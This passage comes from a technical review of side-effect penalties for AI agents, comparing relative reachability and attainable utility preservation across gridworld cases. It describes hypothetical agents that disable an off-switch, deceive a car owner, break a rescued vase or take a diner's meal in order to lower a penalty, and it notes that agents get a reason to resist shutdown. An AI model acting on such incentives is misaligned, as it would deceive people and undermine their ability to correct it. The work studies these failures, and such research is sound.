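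The discount factor also affected relative reachability's score. Turner and colleagues used 0.996, but they acknowledge that, according to Krakovna's group, the undiscounted version passes the vase world even with the inaction baseline. Removing the discount would probably have raised the score to four.

The two studies got different results for one combination that both tested. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the off-switch alone under every penalty in Krakovna's study but disabled it under Turner's AUP variant. The penalty weight may be the reason. Turner's group used a weight of 0.67 for all the AUP planners in every world, and reported that under this variant the agent leaves the switch alone only at weights above 1. At those weights, an AUP agent never finishes its task in the other worlds where it has a goal to reach. Krakovna's group chose a new weight for each world,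 so it could use a high one for the off-switch without affecting performance in the other worlds. Using a single weight for all worlds is a harder test and closer to what a designer would face.

### What the worlds leave out

Both groups designed or chose their worlds to show failures they already knew about. Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding these failures as a bare minimum, and say there may be other bad incentives they have not considered. A later test suggests how much the choice of worlds matters. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which is also a chapter of Turner's thesis, reuses the worlds with the crate and the pacing person but scores the agent on a goal it learns only partway through. When that goal was to reach the target without the side effect, as the worlds were built to test, the AUP agent beat an agent without a penalty by a wide margin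 in both worlds. On 1,000 randomly drawn goals, AUP did better than the agent without a penalty on 78% in the crate world and 49% in the world with the pacing person.

The worlds also favor the rule that counts gains. The rule helps in the off-switch world, but it can also discourage welcome changes. That drawback never appears in the results because neither study includes a welcome change that the task does not already reward.

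The perfect simulators also matter. The model-free version of AUP differs from the full version only in having no simulator to plan with, and it failed the off-switch world. An agent outside a grid world would have to use an imperfect model to predict what would happen if it did nothing, and neither study shows how large the model's errors could be before the penalty stops working. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that current impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents partly because these agents work in complex settings that they cannot fully observe.

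Neither study includes the own-goal penalty, which Turner proposed after both groups had designed their experiments. These worlds would be a poor test of it anyway, because the agent can gain significant power only in the off-switch world.

### Later experiments

No later experiment appears to have run both measures side by side. Each group went on to larger worlds with its own method.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proves that in a deterministic world its reward gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna's group compared this reward with one for being able to return to the starting state, and with no extra reward, but not with AUP. Instead of using a perfect simulator, the agent estimated the results of a no-op from its own experience and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried one. This worked about as well as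 an exact model. Larger worlds were a bigger obstacle. In a world with three boxes and three coins to collect, the exact calculation ran out of memory. With a neural network approximating the calculation, the agent still left an average of about one box per episode where it could not recover it, while an agent without the extra reward left all three that way.

By then Krakovna's group had also gone back to the inaction baseline, because the stepwise baseline misses some delayed damage. So the two groups no longer agreed on using the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues had counted among AUP's better design choices.

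Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife without running relative reachability. They wrote that penalizing losses of reachability achieves similar results to AUP in small worlds but is hard to scale up because of the number of pairs of states. An approximate version would avoid this problem, but a poor result could then come from the approximation rather than the measure.

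Other researchers have used the ideas without repeating the comparison. *Be Considerate* (2021) discusses both measures, but its grid-world tests use a different approach, in which the agent's reward includes a share of what other agents will be able to achieve. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, used random goals and the stepwise baseline, as AUP does, but counted only losses, as relative reachability does. They compared their agent with a standard learning agent and with one that imagines itself in another agent's position. In their simplest world, where a vat stands on the shortest path to the goal, the penalty raised the share of vats left unbroken from about 4% to over 99%.

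## Offsetting: the rescued vase and the open door

In the vase world that both groups ran, some penalties lead the agent to collect its reward for saving a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt, where it breaks. This result favored the stepwise baseline. Researchers later described cases where the stepwise baseline gives the wrong result because people would want the agent to undo something it has done.

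### The vase on the belt

In the version by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries the vase to its end, where it falls off and breaks. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The agent loses no reward by moving, so after the rescue only the penalty can affect what it does. The designers want the agent to stay put.

In the inaction baseline, the vase breaks because nobody lifts it off the belt. The rescued vase therefore deviates from the baseline at every step while it remains whole.

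A model with three states is enough to calculate the penalty: the vase is on the belt, off the belt or broken. Suppose a vase on the belt breaks after one step unless the agent lifts it off, and the agent needs one step to move it on or off. If the vase is off the belt, the agent can reach all three states. It is already in one, and it can reach the on-belt state in one step and the broken state in two steps. If the vase is broken, the agent can reach only that state.

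Without discounting, relative reachability gives the rescued vase a penalty of 0 if it counts only losses, because the agent can still reach every state it could reach in the baseline. If it also counts gains, the penalty is 2/3 per step, because the rescue makes two of the three states newly reachable.

With a discount factor of 0.9, even the version that counts only losses penalizes the agent for rescuing the vase, because it would then need two steps to get a broken one. In the baseline the vase is already broken, so the broken-vase state has a reachability of 1. From the state with the rescued vase, its reachability is 0.9² = 0.81. The loss is 0.19, and averaging over three states gives a penalty of 0.19 / 3, or about 0.063 per step.

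The penalty is small, but the agent incurs it again at every step. If it leaves the vase alone for the whole episode, the penalties total 20 × 0.063, or 1.27, before weighting. If it puts the vase back at the second step, it incurs 0.063 once, then 0.033 while the vase is on the belt, and nothing after the vase breaks, for a total of 0.097 before weighting. The agent keeps its reward of 50 either way, so breaking the vase gives it a higher return at any weight above zero.

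Adjusting the weight doesn't solve the problem. At 300, the highest weight that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent in this model would incur a penalty of 380 by leaving the vase safe and 29 by rescuing it and putting it back. It would still earn 21 from a rescue that didn't save the vase.

### What the experiments found

In the published experiments, every penalty passed in this world with the starting-state and stepwise baselines. The starting-state baseline works here because the vase is whole at the start, so breaking it counts as a loss. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on the discounting and the counting rule. The table shows the published results alongside the penalty per step in the three-state model. For the sample-goals penalty, the two goals are "vase intact" and "vase broken", and the table gives the average change as a share of the maximum reward for either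 goal.

| Measure | Changes counted | Discounting | Penalty per step for a rescued vase | Published result, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Not applicable | No | 0 | Vase stays safe |
| Unreachability | Not applicable | Yes | 0.19 | Agent puts it back |
| Relative reachability | Losses | No | 0 | Vase stays safe |
| Relative reachability | Gains and losses | No | 0.67 | Agent puts it back |
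| Relative reachability | Losses | Yes | 0.06 | Agent puts it back |
| Relative reachability | Gains and losses | Yes | 0.70 | Agent puts it back |
| Sample goals | Losses | Yes | 0.10 | Agent sometimes puts it back |
| Sample goals | Gains and losses | Yes | 0.60 | Agent puts it back |

The vase reliably stays safe only where the penalty for rescuing it is exactly zero. The sample-goals penalty on losses alone passes occasionally, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to convergence problems.

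With the inaction baseline, the agents that Turner and colleagues tested also put the vase back. They compare this to a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

In 2019 Filan, the host of AXRP, collected test cases for such penalties and knew of no published method that failed this one. Relative reachability passes it without discounting, but failed it in both groups' experiments when used with discounting and the inaction baseline.

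*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's safety research blog, describes the deviation measure as a filter on the baseline. The inaction baseline creates an incentive to offset, but the agent does not receive that incentive if the measure gives the rescue no penalty. The post presents this as a minor point because the stepwise baseline seemed better.

The filter works for a more general reason. If nothing happens by chance, an agent can never gain reachable states over time, because it can already reach any state it could reach later. So if a penalty counts only losses and ignores distance, undoing an earlier action can't recover a lost state and can lower the penalty only by preventing a further loss. Putting the vase back prevents no loss, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to do it.

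### Why stepwise comparison leaves nothing to offset

With the stepwise baseline, the agent's first action, lifting the vase, has the same penalty as before. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty is 0.063 with discounting and only losses counted. At the second step, the comparison starts from the state in which the vase has been rescued. If the agent does nothing, the penalty is 0. If it puts the vase back, the penalty is 0.57, because the vase breaks in an inaction rollout. The agent can't recover the 0.063, and undoing the rescue adds a penalty nine times as large.

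This protection depends on the undoing being a separate action. Turner pointed out that an agent could arrange the undoing in advance, for example with a machine that lifts the vase off the belt and then puts it back at the press of one button. The vase ends up broken in both the rollout after the button press and the rollout after a no-op. With a discount factor of 0.9 and every change counted, the penalty is 0.13 for pressing the button and 0.70 for a real rescue. Building the machine might add a penalty, but if the machine is already there, the agent does better by using it.

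The own-goal penalty also leaves the agent nothing to offset, but for a different reason. If the agent's goal gives reward only once, for taking the vase off the belt, the agent can get no more reward after the rescue, whether the vase is whole or broken. The penalty is therefore 0 whatever the agent does next. Waiting also loses the agent no reward, and in that case Turner's rule has it do nothing. The result would be the same with the inaction baseline, so here the measure itself removes the incentive to offset.

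### The door left open

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna's group describes an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. It can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which takes a little time.

Closing the door is offsetting because it undoes one of the agent's own actions, and any owner would want it. To see how a penalty applies to it, we can count a broken vase as a loss of 0.5, as in the four-state room, and ignore the short delay before the wind arrives.

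With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the 0.5 penalty when it opens the door, because doing nothing afterwards would lead to a broken vase. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase. If the agent walks away, the vase breaks, but the penalty is 0 because it would also have broken if the agent had stood still. If the agent closes the door, the vase survives, which is better than the baseline. A penalty on losses alone gives 0 for this, so the agent gains nothing by spending time on it. A penalty on every change gives another 0.5, the same as for breaking a second vase.

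In the inaction baseline, the door stays shut and the vase stays whole. A vase broken because of the open door adds 0.5 to the penalty at every step from then on. Closing the door in time avoids that penalty, so the agent closes it if the penalty weight is high enough to justify the delay.

The door example led Krakovna's group to return to the inaction baseline, which it calls the initial mode, as opposed to the stepwise mode. The argument is sound, but the group's experiments included neither the door nor any other world that tests for unwanted offsetting. The group also acknowledges that the initial mode brings back the problem of the vase on the belt.

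Krakovna described the same failure with higher stakes, in an agent that must accelerate a car along a straight road to reach its destination. Once the car is moving, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if the agent does nothing. A stepwise penalty applies when the agent accelerates, but after that the accident is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to brake.

### The half-built nuclear plant

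Adam Gleave proposed a case that tests whether a penalty depends too much on the order of an agent's actions. An agent has to build a working nuclear power plant. It has built enough for the plant to start running soon but has not yet added the safety features, so if it stops now, the plant will release radiation.

The stepwise baseline fails here as it does with the door. The agent incurs the penalty for the radiation at the step that makes the plant able to run. After that, the leak is what would happen if the agent did nothing, so adding the safety features doesn't reduce the penalty. If the penalty counts every change, adding them incurs as large a penalty as causing the leak.

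An agent that plans ahead can avoid this by building the safety features first, so that stopping would never cause a leak. The stepwise penalty gives it a good reason to. But that doesn't help if the agent learns of the danger only after it has acted, or if the dangerous order is the only one available. A surgical robot, for example, has to open the patient before it can close the wound. At the first cut, a rollout of doing nothing ends in the patient's death, so the robot incurs the full penalty for an operation that would have gone well.

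This strictness has some merit. Turner wanted a penalty to count plans that would do great damage if the agent were shut down halfway, and gave the example of juggling bombs, which is safe only while the juggler keeps going. The stepwise baseline discourages such plans, but it gives the agent no reason to finish safely once it has started one.

The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world that has no plant and no leak, so adding the safety features lowers the penalty. But if the penalty counts every change, the plant itself also adds to it, which gives the agent a reason to take the plant apart once it has been rewarded for building it.

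### The pink car

The strongest case against the inaction baseline comes from *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. It describes an AI with the task of painting all cars pink while changing as little else as possible. People noticing the new color is a change that would not have happened without the AI, so the AI can reduce its measured impact by obscuring their vision. The article also describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

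The arithmetic for one car and one owner is the same as for the vase in the four-state room. The car is white or pink, and the agent can repaint it. The owner either has noticed a pink car or has not, and noticing cannot be undone. In the inaction baseline, all four states are reachable. Once the owner has noticed, only two are, so the loss is 0.5 at every step. The agent can avoid this loss by tricking the owner so that they never notice the pink car.

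Closing the door reduces the agent's penalty by the same amount. In both cases, one of the agent's actions will cause a lasting change unless it steps in. An agent using the combination that passed the vase world, undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline and only losses counted, therefore closes the door and deceives the owner.

The stepwise baseline handles the car correctly and the door incorrectly for the same reason. The agent incurs the 0.5 penalty when it paints the car, and after that the owner's noticing is the default. Deceiving the owner therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and it adds another 0.5 if the penalty counts every change. An agent that could arrange the deception before painting would still benefit from it, as with the machine that returns the vase.

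Lindner and colleagues suggest that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to the task, such as opening the door, and undesirable when it undoes a consequence of completing the task, such as the vase being whole. This rule gives the right answer for the owner of the pink car, because the owner's noticing is a consequence of completing the task and so should not be offset.

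"Low impact" gives a counterexample to the rule that an AI should leave the consequences of its finished job alone. If the AI paints cars with tiny machines that copy themselves, their spread is a consequence of the finished job, but everyone would want the AI to stop it. The article considers another rule, that an effect is acceptable if most ways of doing the task would lead to it. Most ways of painting a car lead to the owner noticing, while few release machines that spread. But if the task is to shut down a nuclear plant, people would want the AI to release as little radiation as possible, whatever the typical amount is. The article leaves open whether any rule can separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones without information about what people value. As a fallback, it suggests using the measure to show operators the largest effects of a plan and letting them decide.

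### Attempts to get both kinds of case right

Krakovna's group proposed to keep the inaction baseline and change the task reward. The designers would reward the agent at every step while the vase is whole, instead of once for lifting it. They reason that designers can't list everything an agent should avoid, but should be able to say what the task is meant to achieve.

In the three-state model, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each of the 20 steps on which the vase is whole. With discounting and a penalty that counts only losses, leaving the rescued vase alone is better than putting it back if the penalty weight is below about 15. If the penalty counts every change, the weight has to be below about 1.4. A designer who needs a higher weight to protect other things in the room must also raise the reward for the vase.

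Lindner and colleagues have three objections to using rewards to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks have no final state to reward, because the agent receives its reward gradually. An agent that is rewarded for as long as the task stays complete has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

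In the pink car example, rewarding the agent for each step on which the car is pink stops it from repainting the car white, but it can still deceive the owner. The designers would also have to reward the agent when the owner notices the color, and then for whatever follows from that. Lindner and colleagues argue more generally that people often do a task for its consequences, and that nobody can assign a reward to all of them except in simple tasks.

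Krakovna also suggested a hybrid for tasks with rare rewards, which restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent receives one. After the rescue, the new baseline begins with the vase off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. On the way to the shop, the agent has not yet received a reward, so the baseline is still the house with its door shut, and the agent has a reason to close the door. Once the agent is rewarded for painting the car, the new baseline includes the owner noticing.

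The hybrid handles those three cases, but its success depends on when the reward arrives. If the designers reward the agent as soon as the nuclear plant can generate power, the leak becomes part of the new baseline and the agent has no reason to add the safety features. Krakovna would therefore also run inaction rollouts at each restart, so that the agent is penalized for damage already on its way. These rollouts would count the leak, but they would also count the owner noticing, which again gives the agent a reason to arrange the deception before it finishes painting.

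### What the disagreement depends on

The table shows what an agent would do in each case under relative reachability, assuming that it has already taken the action in question, that the weight is high enough to matter and that the task gives its reward only once.

| Case | What people want | Inaction baseline, gains and losses | Inaction baseline, losses only, no discounting | Stepwise baseline |
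|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the belt | Leave it off | Puts it back | Leaves it off | Leaves it off |
| Open door | Close it | Closes it | Closes it | Leaves it open |
| Nuclear plant | Add the safety features | Adds them or dismantles the plant | Adds them | Leaves them out |
| Pink car | Let the owner notice | Prevents it | Prevents it | Lets the owner notice |

Replacing relative reachability with the sample-goals penalty would not change the first or last column of results, as long as some of the goals depend on the vase, the radiation or the owner. Replacing the inaction baseline with the stepwise one changes the outcome in every row if the penalty counts gains and losses, and in three of the four rows if it counts only losses without discounting. The disagreement over offsetting is therefore mainly about the baseline.

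The own-goal penalty is the exception. An agent whose goal is to reach the shop can reach it equally well whether or not the vase at home breaks, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door under any of the three baselines. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to deceive the owner of the pink car, unless the owner's reaction would affect how much reward the agent can still earn.

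## Interference: stopping someone from eating their meal

The starting-state baseline works well in the vase world, where the agent has to keep a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, but it fails in the sushi world. There, a dish moves one square along a belt after each of the agent's actions, and a diner eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to the other side of the room, but it can step onto the belt and push the dish off. If it does this to lower its penalty, it is interfering.

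### The dish on the belt

The three-state model of the vase also fits the dish, which is on the belt, off the belt or eaten. The timing is the same, so the agent can reach all three states until the dish is eaten, and only the eaten state afterward.

The starting-state baseline always has the dish on the belt, so the finished meal counts as a loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.63 at every step after the meal, but only 0.06 if the agent has taken the dish. For the sample-goals penalty with the goals "dish uneaten" and "dish eaten", the average change is 0.55 of the maximum after the meal and 0.05 after the agent takes the dish. Under either measure, the agent avoids about nine-tenths of its penalty by stopping the diner from eating.

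The diner also eats the dish in the inaction and stepwise baselines, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. The table gives the relative reachability penalty without discounting.

| Baseline | Changes counted | Diner eats | Agent takes the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Losses | 0.67 per step | 0 |
| Starting state | Gains and losses | 0.67 per step | 0 |
| Inaction | Losses | 0 | 0 |
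| Inaction | Gains and losses | 0 | 0.67 per step |
| Stepwise inaction | Losses | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | 0 | 0.67 once |

Only the starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to take the dish.

### Results in the sushi and pallet worlds

The experimental results match the table. In Krakovna's 2019 comparison, agents with either relative reachability or the sample-goals penalty took the dish when the baseline was the starting state. They left it alone with the other two baselines.

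Unreachability is the exception, because it passed even with the starting-state baseline. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains that the agent can never get back to the starting state in this world, because the belt has moved on and the agent cannot return the dish to its starting square. Unreachability is therefore 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. This constant penalty only gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, and the quickest route leaves the dish alone. On AXRP, Krakovna called the result an artifact of the grid world. In the three-state model, where the agent can put the dish back, unreachability without discounting is 1 after the meal and 0 if the agent has taken the dish, so the agent interferes.

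An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found that an agent penalized for being unable to return to the start did remove the dish. That world had no goal or reward. A constant penalty would have given the agent no reason to prefer either behavior, which may be why the result changed when the agent got a goal.

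Turner and colleagues tested for interference with a pallet that moves toward a person and stops if the agent touches it. Of the seven agents they ran, only the one with the starting-state version of AUP blocked the pallet. Relative reachability let it through because it used the inaction baseline. They did not run unreachability, so we can't tell whether its result in the sushi world would hold in the pallet world.

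### The future-task reward

Krakovna's group later tried to define interference exactly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from a reward for keeping options open, instead of a penalty for losing them. At each step there is a chance of 1 − γ that the current task ends and a new one begins in whatever state the agent has left behind. The new task is to reach a state drawn at random. The agent's extra reward is its expected success:

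$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\,(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of its goal from state s. In the state where the current task ends, the factor 1 − γ becomes 1. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, the sum is the average reachability of all states.

To test such a reward for interference, the designers specify a baseline policy π′, such as always doing nothing. They then remove the task reward and calculate what each policy earns from the extra reward alone:

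$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{aux}(s_k)\right]$$

There is an interference incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy. An agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the default.

The paper's smallest example has two states, "dish" and "no dish". The default action leads from "dish" to "no dish", and no action leads back. The other action keeps the dish where it is. Suppose there are two equally likely future tasks, being in "dish" and being in "no dish", and the discount factor is 0.9. In the "dish" state, the agent has already completed one task and is one step from completing the other, so it scores (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95. In the "no dish" state, it scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. Keeping the dish scores 0.95 at every later step, compared with 0.5 for following the default. With a β of 1, the discounted totals, including the first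 step that both policies share, are 0.95 and 0.545.

The agent gains by holding the dish whenever the "dish" task is more than 1 − γ times as likely as the "no dish" task, so the tasks need not be equally likely. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the incentive disappears only if the "no dish" task is at least ten times as likely as the "dish" task.

The remedy is to reward the agent only for future tasks that could also be completed from the baseline. An imaginary reference agent follows the baseline policy for as long as the real agent has been acting, and then both attempt the same future task. The real agent gets its reward only when both have reached the goal, so if it arrives first, it has to wait. Its value for the task is γ raised to the number of steps the slower agent needs.

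In the example, the reference agent has no dish and can never complete the "dish" task, so that task is worth nothing to either agent. Holding on to the dish therefore scores (0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.45, against 0.5 for the default. The discounted totals are 0.50 and 0.545 respectively, so the agent does best by letting the dish go.

The group's experiment in the sushi world gave the same result. The agent interfered once per episode without the filter and never with it. When a neural network approximated the values, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it.

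### What the proof covers

The paper proves that the filtered reward never creates an interference incentive in a deterministic world. At every moment and for every task, the real agent either needs at least as many steps as the reference agent or has to wait for it. The real agent can therefore earn no more than the reference agent would earn alone, which is what the baseline policy earns.

The same test is even easier to apply to penalties. A penalty is never negative, so if doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, no policy can have a lower one. In a deterministic world, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under both relative reachability and the sample-goals penalty, with the inaction or stepwise baseline and either counting rule. The starting-state baseline fails the test because doing nothing is penalized once the diner eats. Whether a penalty creates interference in this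 sense therefore depends on the baseline, not on which of these two measures is used.

Replacing a penalty with a reward makes a difference if the baseline is stepwise. Suppose the agent has already pushed the dish off the belt. A stepwise reference agent starts from the agent's previous state, so it has the dish too, and the filter no longer removes the tasks that need it. In the three-state model with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent scores 0.90 at each later step, compared with 0.33 once the meal has been eaten, so it gains by taking the dish. A stepwise penalty is zero in both situations because it never rewards extra options. The future-task reward avoids this problem by using the inaction baseline.

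### When the diner may not come

The comparison is more complicated when the person might not come. On AXRP, Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should let them eat if they come, and otherwise leave the dish alone.

Suppose the designers average the baseline over both possibilities, so that the state with an uneaten dish has a reachability of 0.9. If the visitor comes and eats, that reachability falls to 0. It falls by the same amount if nobody comes and the agent throws the dish away. The agent would therefore incur the same penalty for letting the visitor eat as for destroying the dish, and it could avoid the penalty by hiding the dish when the visitor appears.

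Krakovna would therefore compare the agent with what would have happened on this particular occasion. In a simulator, the designers can do this by running the world twice with the same random seed, the number that determines all the chance events. She found this unsatisfying because it is unclear how anyone could do the same in the real world.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each outcome under the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, though in 2021 they knew of no method that did this. In a chaotic world, small disturbances make any two runs differ greatly, so comparing single runs would penalize almost everything the agent does. If the agent does nothing, the dish has the same 10% chance of disappearing as under the baseline, so there is no penalty. Hiding the dish from every visitor lowers that chance to 0, so the agent is penalized.

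But probabilities can match even when individual people lose out. An agent could hide the dish from every visitor, so that none of them ever ate it, and still keep the chance of losing the dish at 10% by throwing it away on one in nine of the days when nobody came. Krakovna's comparison would detect this, if anyone could carry it out.

### When the dish is in the way

The formal definition only covers an agent without a task. As Filan pointed out to Krakovna, it requires the baseline policy to be the best one in that situation but does not specify how the penalty should rank other policies. Two penalties can satisfy the definition and still lead to different behavior once the agent has something to gain from taking the dish.

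The sushi and pallet worlds do not test this, because in both the fastest route to the goal avoids interference. Suppose instead that the dish is on the fastest route and pushing it aside saves two steps. With the values from the room with the vase, the direct route is worth 7.29 and the detour 5.90, so the agent gains 1.39 by pushing the dish aside. The table shows the penalty for the dish alone with the stepwise baseline, assuming the agent pushes it aside at the first step, and the lowest penalty weight that would make the agent take the detour.

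| Measure | Changes counted | Discounting | Penalty for taking the dish | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Losses | No | 0 | No weight is enough |
| Relative reachability | Losses | Yes | 0.06 | 22 |
| Sample goals | Losses | Yes | 0.10 | 15 |
| Relative reachability | Gains and losses | No | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| Relative reachability | Gains and losses | Yes | 0.70 | 2.0 |
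| Sample goals | Gains and losses | Yes | 0.60 | 2.3 |

At a penalty weight of 10, all penalties that count only losses let the agent take the dish, while all those that count gains prevent it. Undiscounted relative reachability counts no loss when the agent takes the dish, just as it counted none for the rescued vase, and it does not account for the diner's hunger.

The 2018 experiments show a small sign of this gap. In a few episodes, the agent with undiscounted relative reachability pushed the dish off the belt by accident and then had no reason to put it back. An agent with a distance penalty, which counts changes in both directions, did slightly better. Krakovna and colleagues expected discounting, or a goal away from the belt, to solve the problem. Moving the goal would prevent the accidents, but it would not help if the agent had a use for the dish.

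The formal definition does not classify this as interference, because the agent takes the dish to do its task, but the diner still loses the meal. The own-goal penalty doesn't protect the meal under either counting rule, because the diner's eating doesn't affect how much reward the agent can still collect.

### The same belt with a vase on it

A penalty that also counts gains discourages the agent from interfering with the sushi, but it penalizes rescuing a vase just as much. In the 2018 experiments, the sushi and vase worlds were identical except that the agent was rewarded for taking the vase off the belt. In both, an object moves toward an irreversible event that the agent can prevent. People want the agent to save the vase but let the sushi be eaten.

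A measure calculated only from the states, the possible moves and the baseline must give the same number in both worlds. If that number is zero, the measure does nothing to stop an agent from taking the sushi. If it is positive, the measure discourages the rescue as much as the theft. The agents behaved differently in the two worlds because the designers had built their own preferences into the task reward.

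Krakovna described this as a division of labor between the task reward and the impact measure. It works only if the designers anticipated the vase. If an agent with some other task passes a vase that is about to fall, a penalty on every change discourages the agent from catching it, and a penalty on losses alone gives the agent no reason to do so.

Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the task reward cannot make up for the missing information. An AI runs a chemical plant and gets more reward for producing more, minus a penalty for the mass of waste released. If one reaction releases a tonne of toxic gas and another releases three tonnes of oxygen for the same output, the AI chooses the toxic gas at any penalty weight above zero. A higher weight can make the AI shut the plant down, but not choose the oxygen. They also point out that the penalty would discourage the AI from removing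 carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so. They conclude that a deviation measure needs some notion of value, and that nobody knows how to specify that notion well.

On AXRP, Krakovna repeated her view that an impact measure probably can't be useful without information about human values, and credited the point to Shah. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters only if the water was special to someone, which can't be determined from the physical change. She thought human preferences could enter through the features that describe the world or through the weights on different future tasks. An agent trained on household tasks might already have learned suitable features, such as the color of a vase, which a measure could use instead of the positions of molecules.

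This raises the question of why designers should use an impact measure instead of simply teaching the agent what people value. Krakovna was unsure, but she suggested that a separate term for low impact would make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret.

Turner had hoped for the opposite. In 2018 he argued that a measure should not depend on human values, because designers need it most when their attempt to give the agent the right values has failed. A measure that relied on the same learned values could fail along with them. The online essay *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes a later version of this hope, in which an impact measure might stop a powerful agent from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". The essay expresses skepticism that impact measures can do this.

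Shah objected to Turner that no measure could be independent of values, rule out every catastrophe and still allow useful work, though he said he had not proved this. He imagined a society that cared above all about humans being the best at the board game Go. For that society, a program that beat the champions would be a catastrophe, but a measure with no information about values would have no basis for forbidding it. Turner replied that people's actual goals are not like that. Real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, whereas people who lose at Go can switch the program off and carry on.

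The two belts show that a measure can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without information about human values, because it would have to give different answers to identical problems. They don't rule out Turner's narrower aim of preventing disasters, since a missed meal and a rescued vase are both minor. Refuting that aim in the same way would require a disaster and a harmless change with the same structure, described in the same terms. Still, the choice of terms already brings in some information about people, as the disputes over distant stars and air molecules showed. By 2020 Turner no longer endorsed his list of criteria, which had included independence from human values.

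## Irreversible changes that do no harm

Many useful tasks include a step that nobody can undo. Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes a system that has to make white bread from wheat. It must first grind the wheat into flour, which nobody can turn back into wheat. People want the system to go ahead, or perhaps to ask them first. Filan knew of no method that stopped the system from making the bread, as long as the designers kept the penalty weight low enough, as they must for the omelette.

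How low the penalty weight must be for the agent to bake depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an agent can turn wheat into flour and flour into bread, but can't reverse either step. Bread earns a reward of 10, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With undiscounted relative reachability and the stepwise baseline, grinding and baking each put one of the three states out of reach, so the penalties total 0.67. In the inaction baseline, the wheat is never ground, so the penalty is 0.33 after grinding and 0.67 at each of the 19 later steps, or 13 in total. The agent therefore bakes at any weight below 15 with the stepwise baseline, but only below about 0.77 with the inaction baseline.

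Three sample goals, for having wheat, flour and bread, give the same figures if the discount factor is close to 1. Under the own-goal penalty, grinding is the best next step toward the loaf, and the penalty would be the same if the agent could turn the flour back into wheat.

The baker also tears open a packet of yeast, drops crumbs and stirs the air in the kitchen. These changes can't be undone exactly, but nobody minds them. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of defining low impact, because whatever an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles, and the differences grow with time. They want to prevent only the important differences. They write that it hardly matters if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been.

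### The box in the corner

A penalty should at least distinguish large irreversible changes from small ones, and the box world tests this. A box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved out again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later.

Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues explain that an agent that pushes the box back from the right ends up on the other side of the box, so the agent cannot restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both pushes.

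A simplified version with four states shows what relative reachability adds. In the first state, the box is at its starting place and the agent is on the near side. In the second, the box is at the right. In the third, the box is back at its starting place and the agent is on the far side. In the fourth, the box is in the corner. The agent can reach all four states from the first, two after pushing the box right, and only one after pushing it into the corner. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore 0.5 for the recoverable push and 0.75 for the push into the corner.

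In the experiment, each move reduced the agent's reward by 1 and reaching the goal added 50. If the safe route is two moves longer, a penalty difference of 0.25 between the routes is enough to make the agent prefer the safe one at any weight above 8. Unreachability adds the same penalty to both routes, so no weight makes the agent choose the safe one. With the inaction baseline, it even gives the agent a reason to hurry, because the penalty of 1 recurs at every step until the agent reaches the goal.

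This explains why, with every baseline, unreachability failed the box world while relative reachability and the sample-goals penalty passed it. The failure here comes from the measure, not the baseline.

Measures that count changes have a similar fault. Turner and colleagues point out that such a penalty is the same for a moved box as for a wedged one. In SafeLife, they tested a penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where nothing appeared at random, it limited side effects about as well as AUP or better, but the agent earned less reward. The test favored this penalty because the hidden score counted changes to green cells. In the fourth task, where yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

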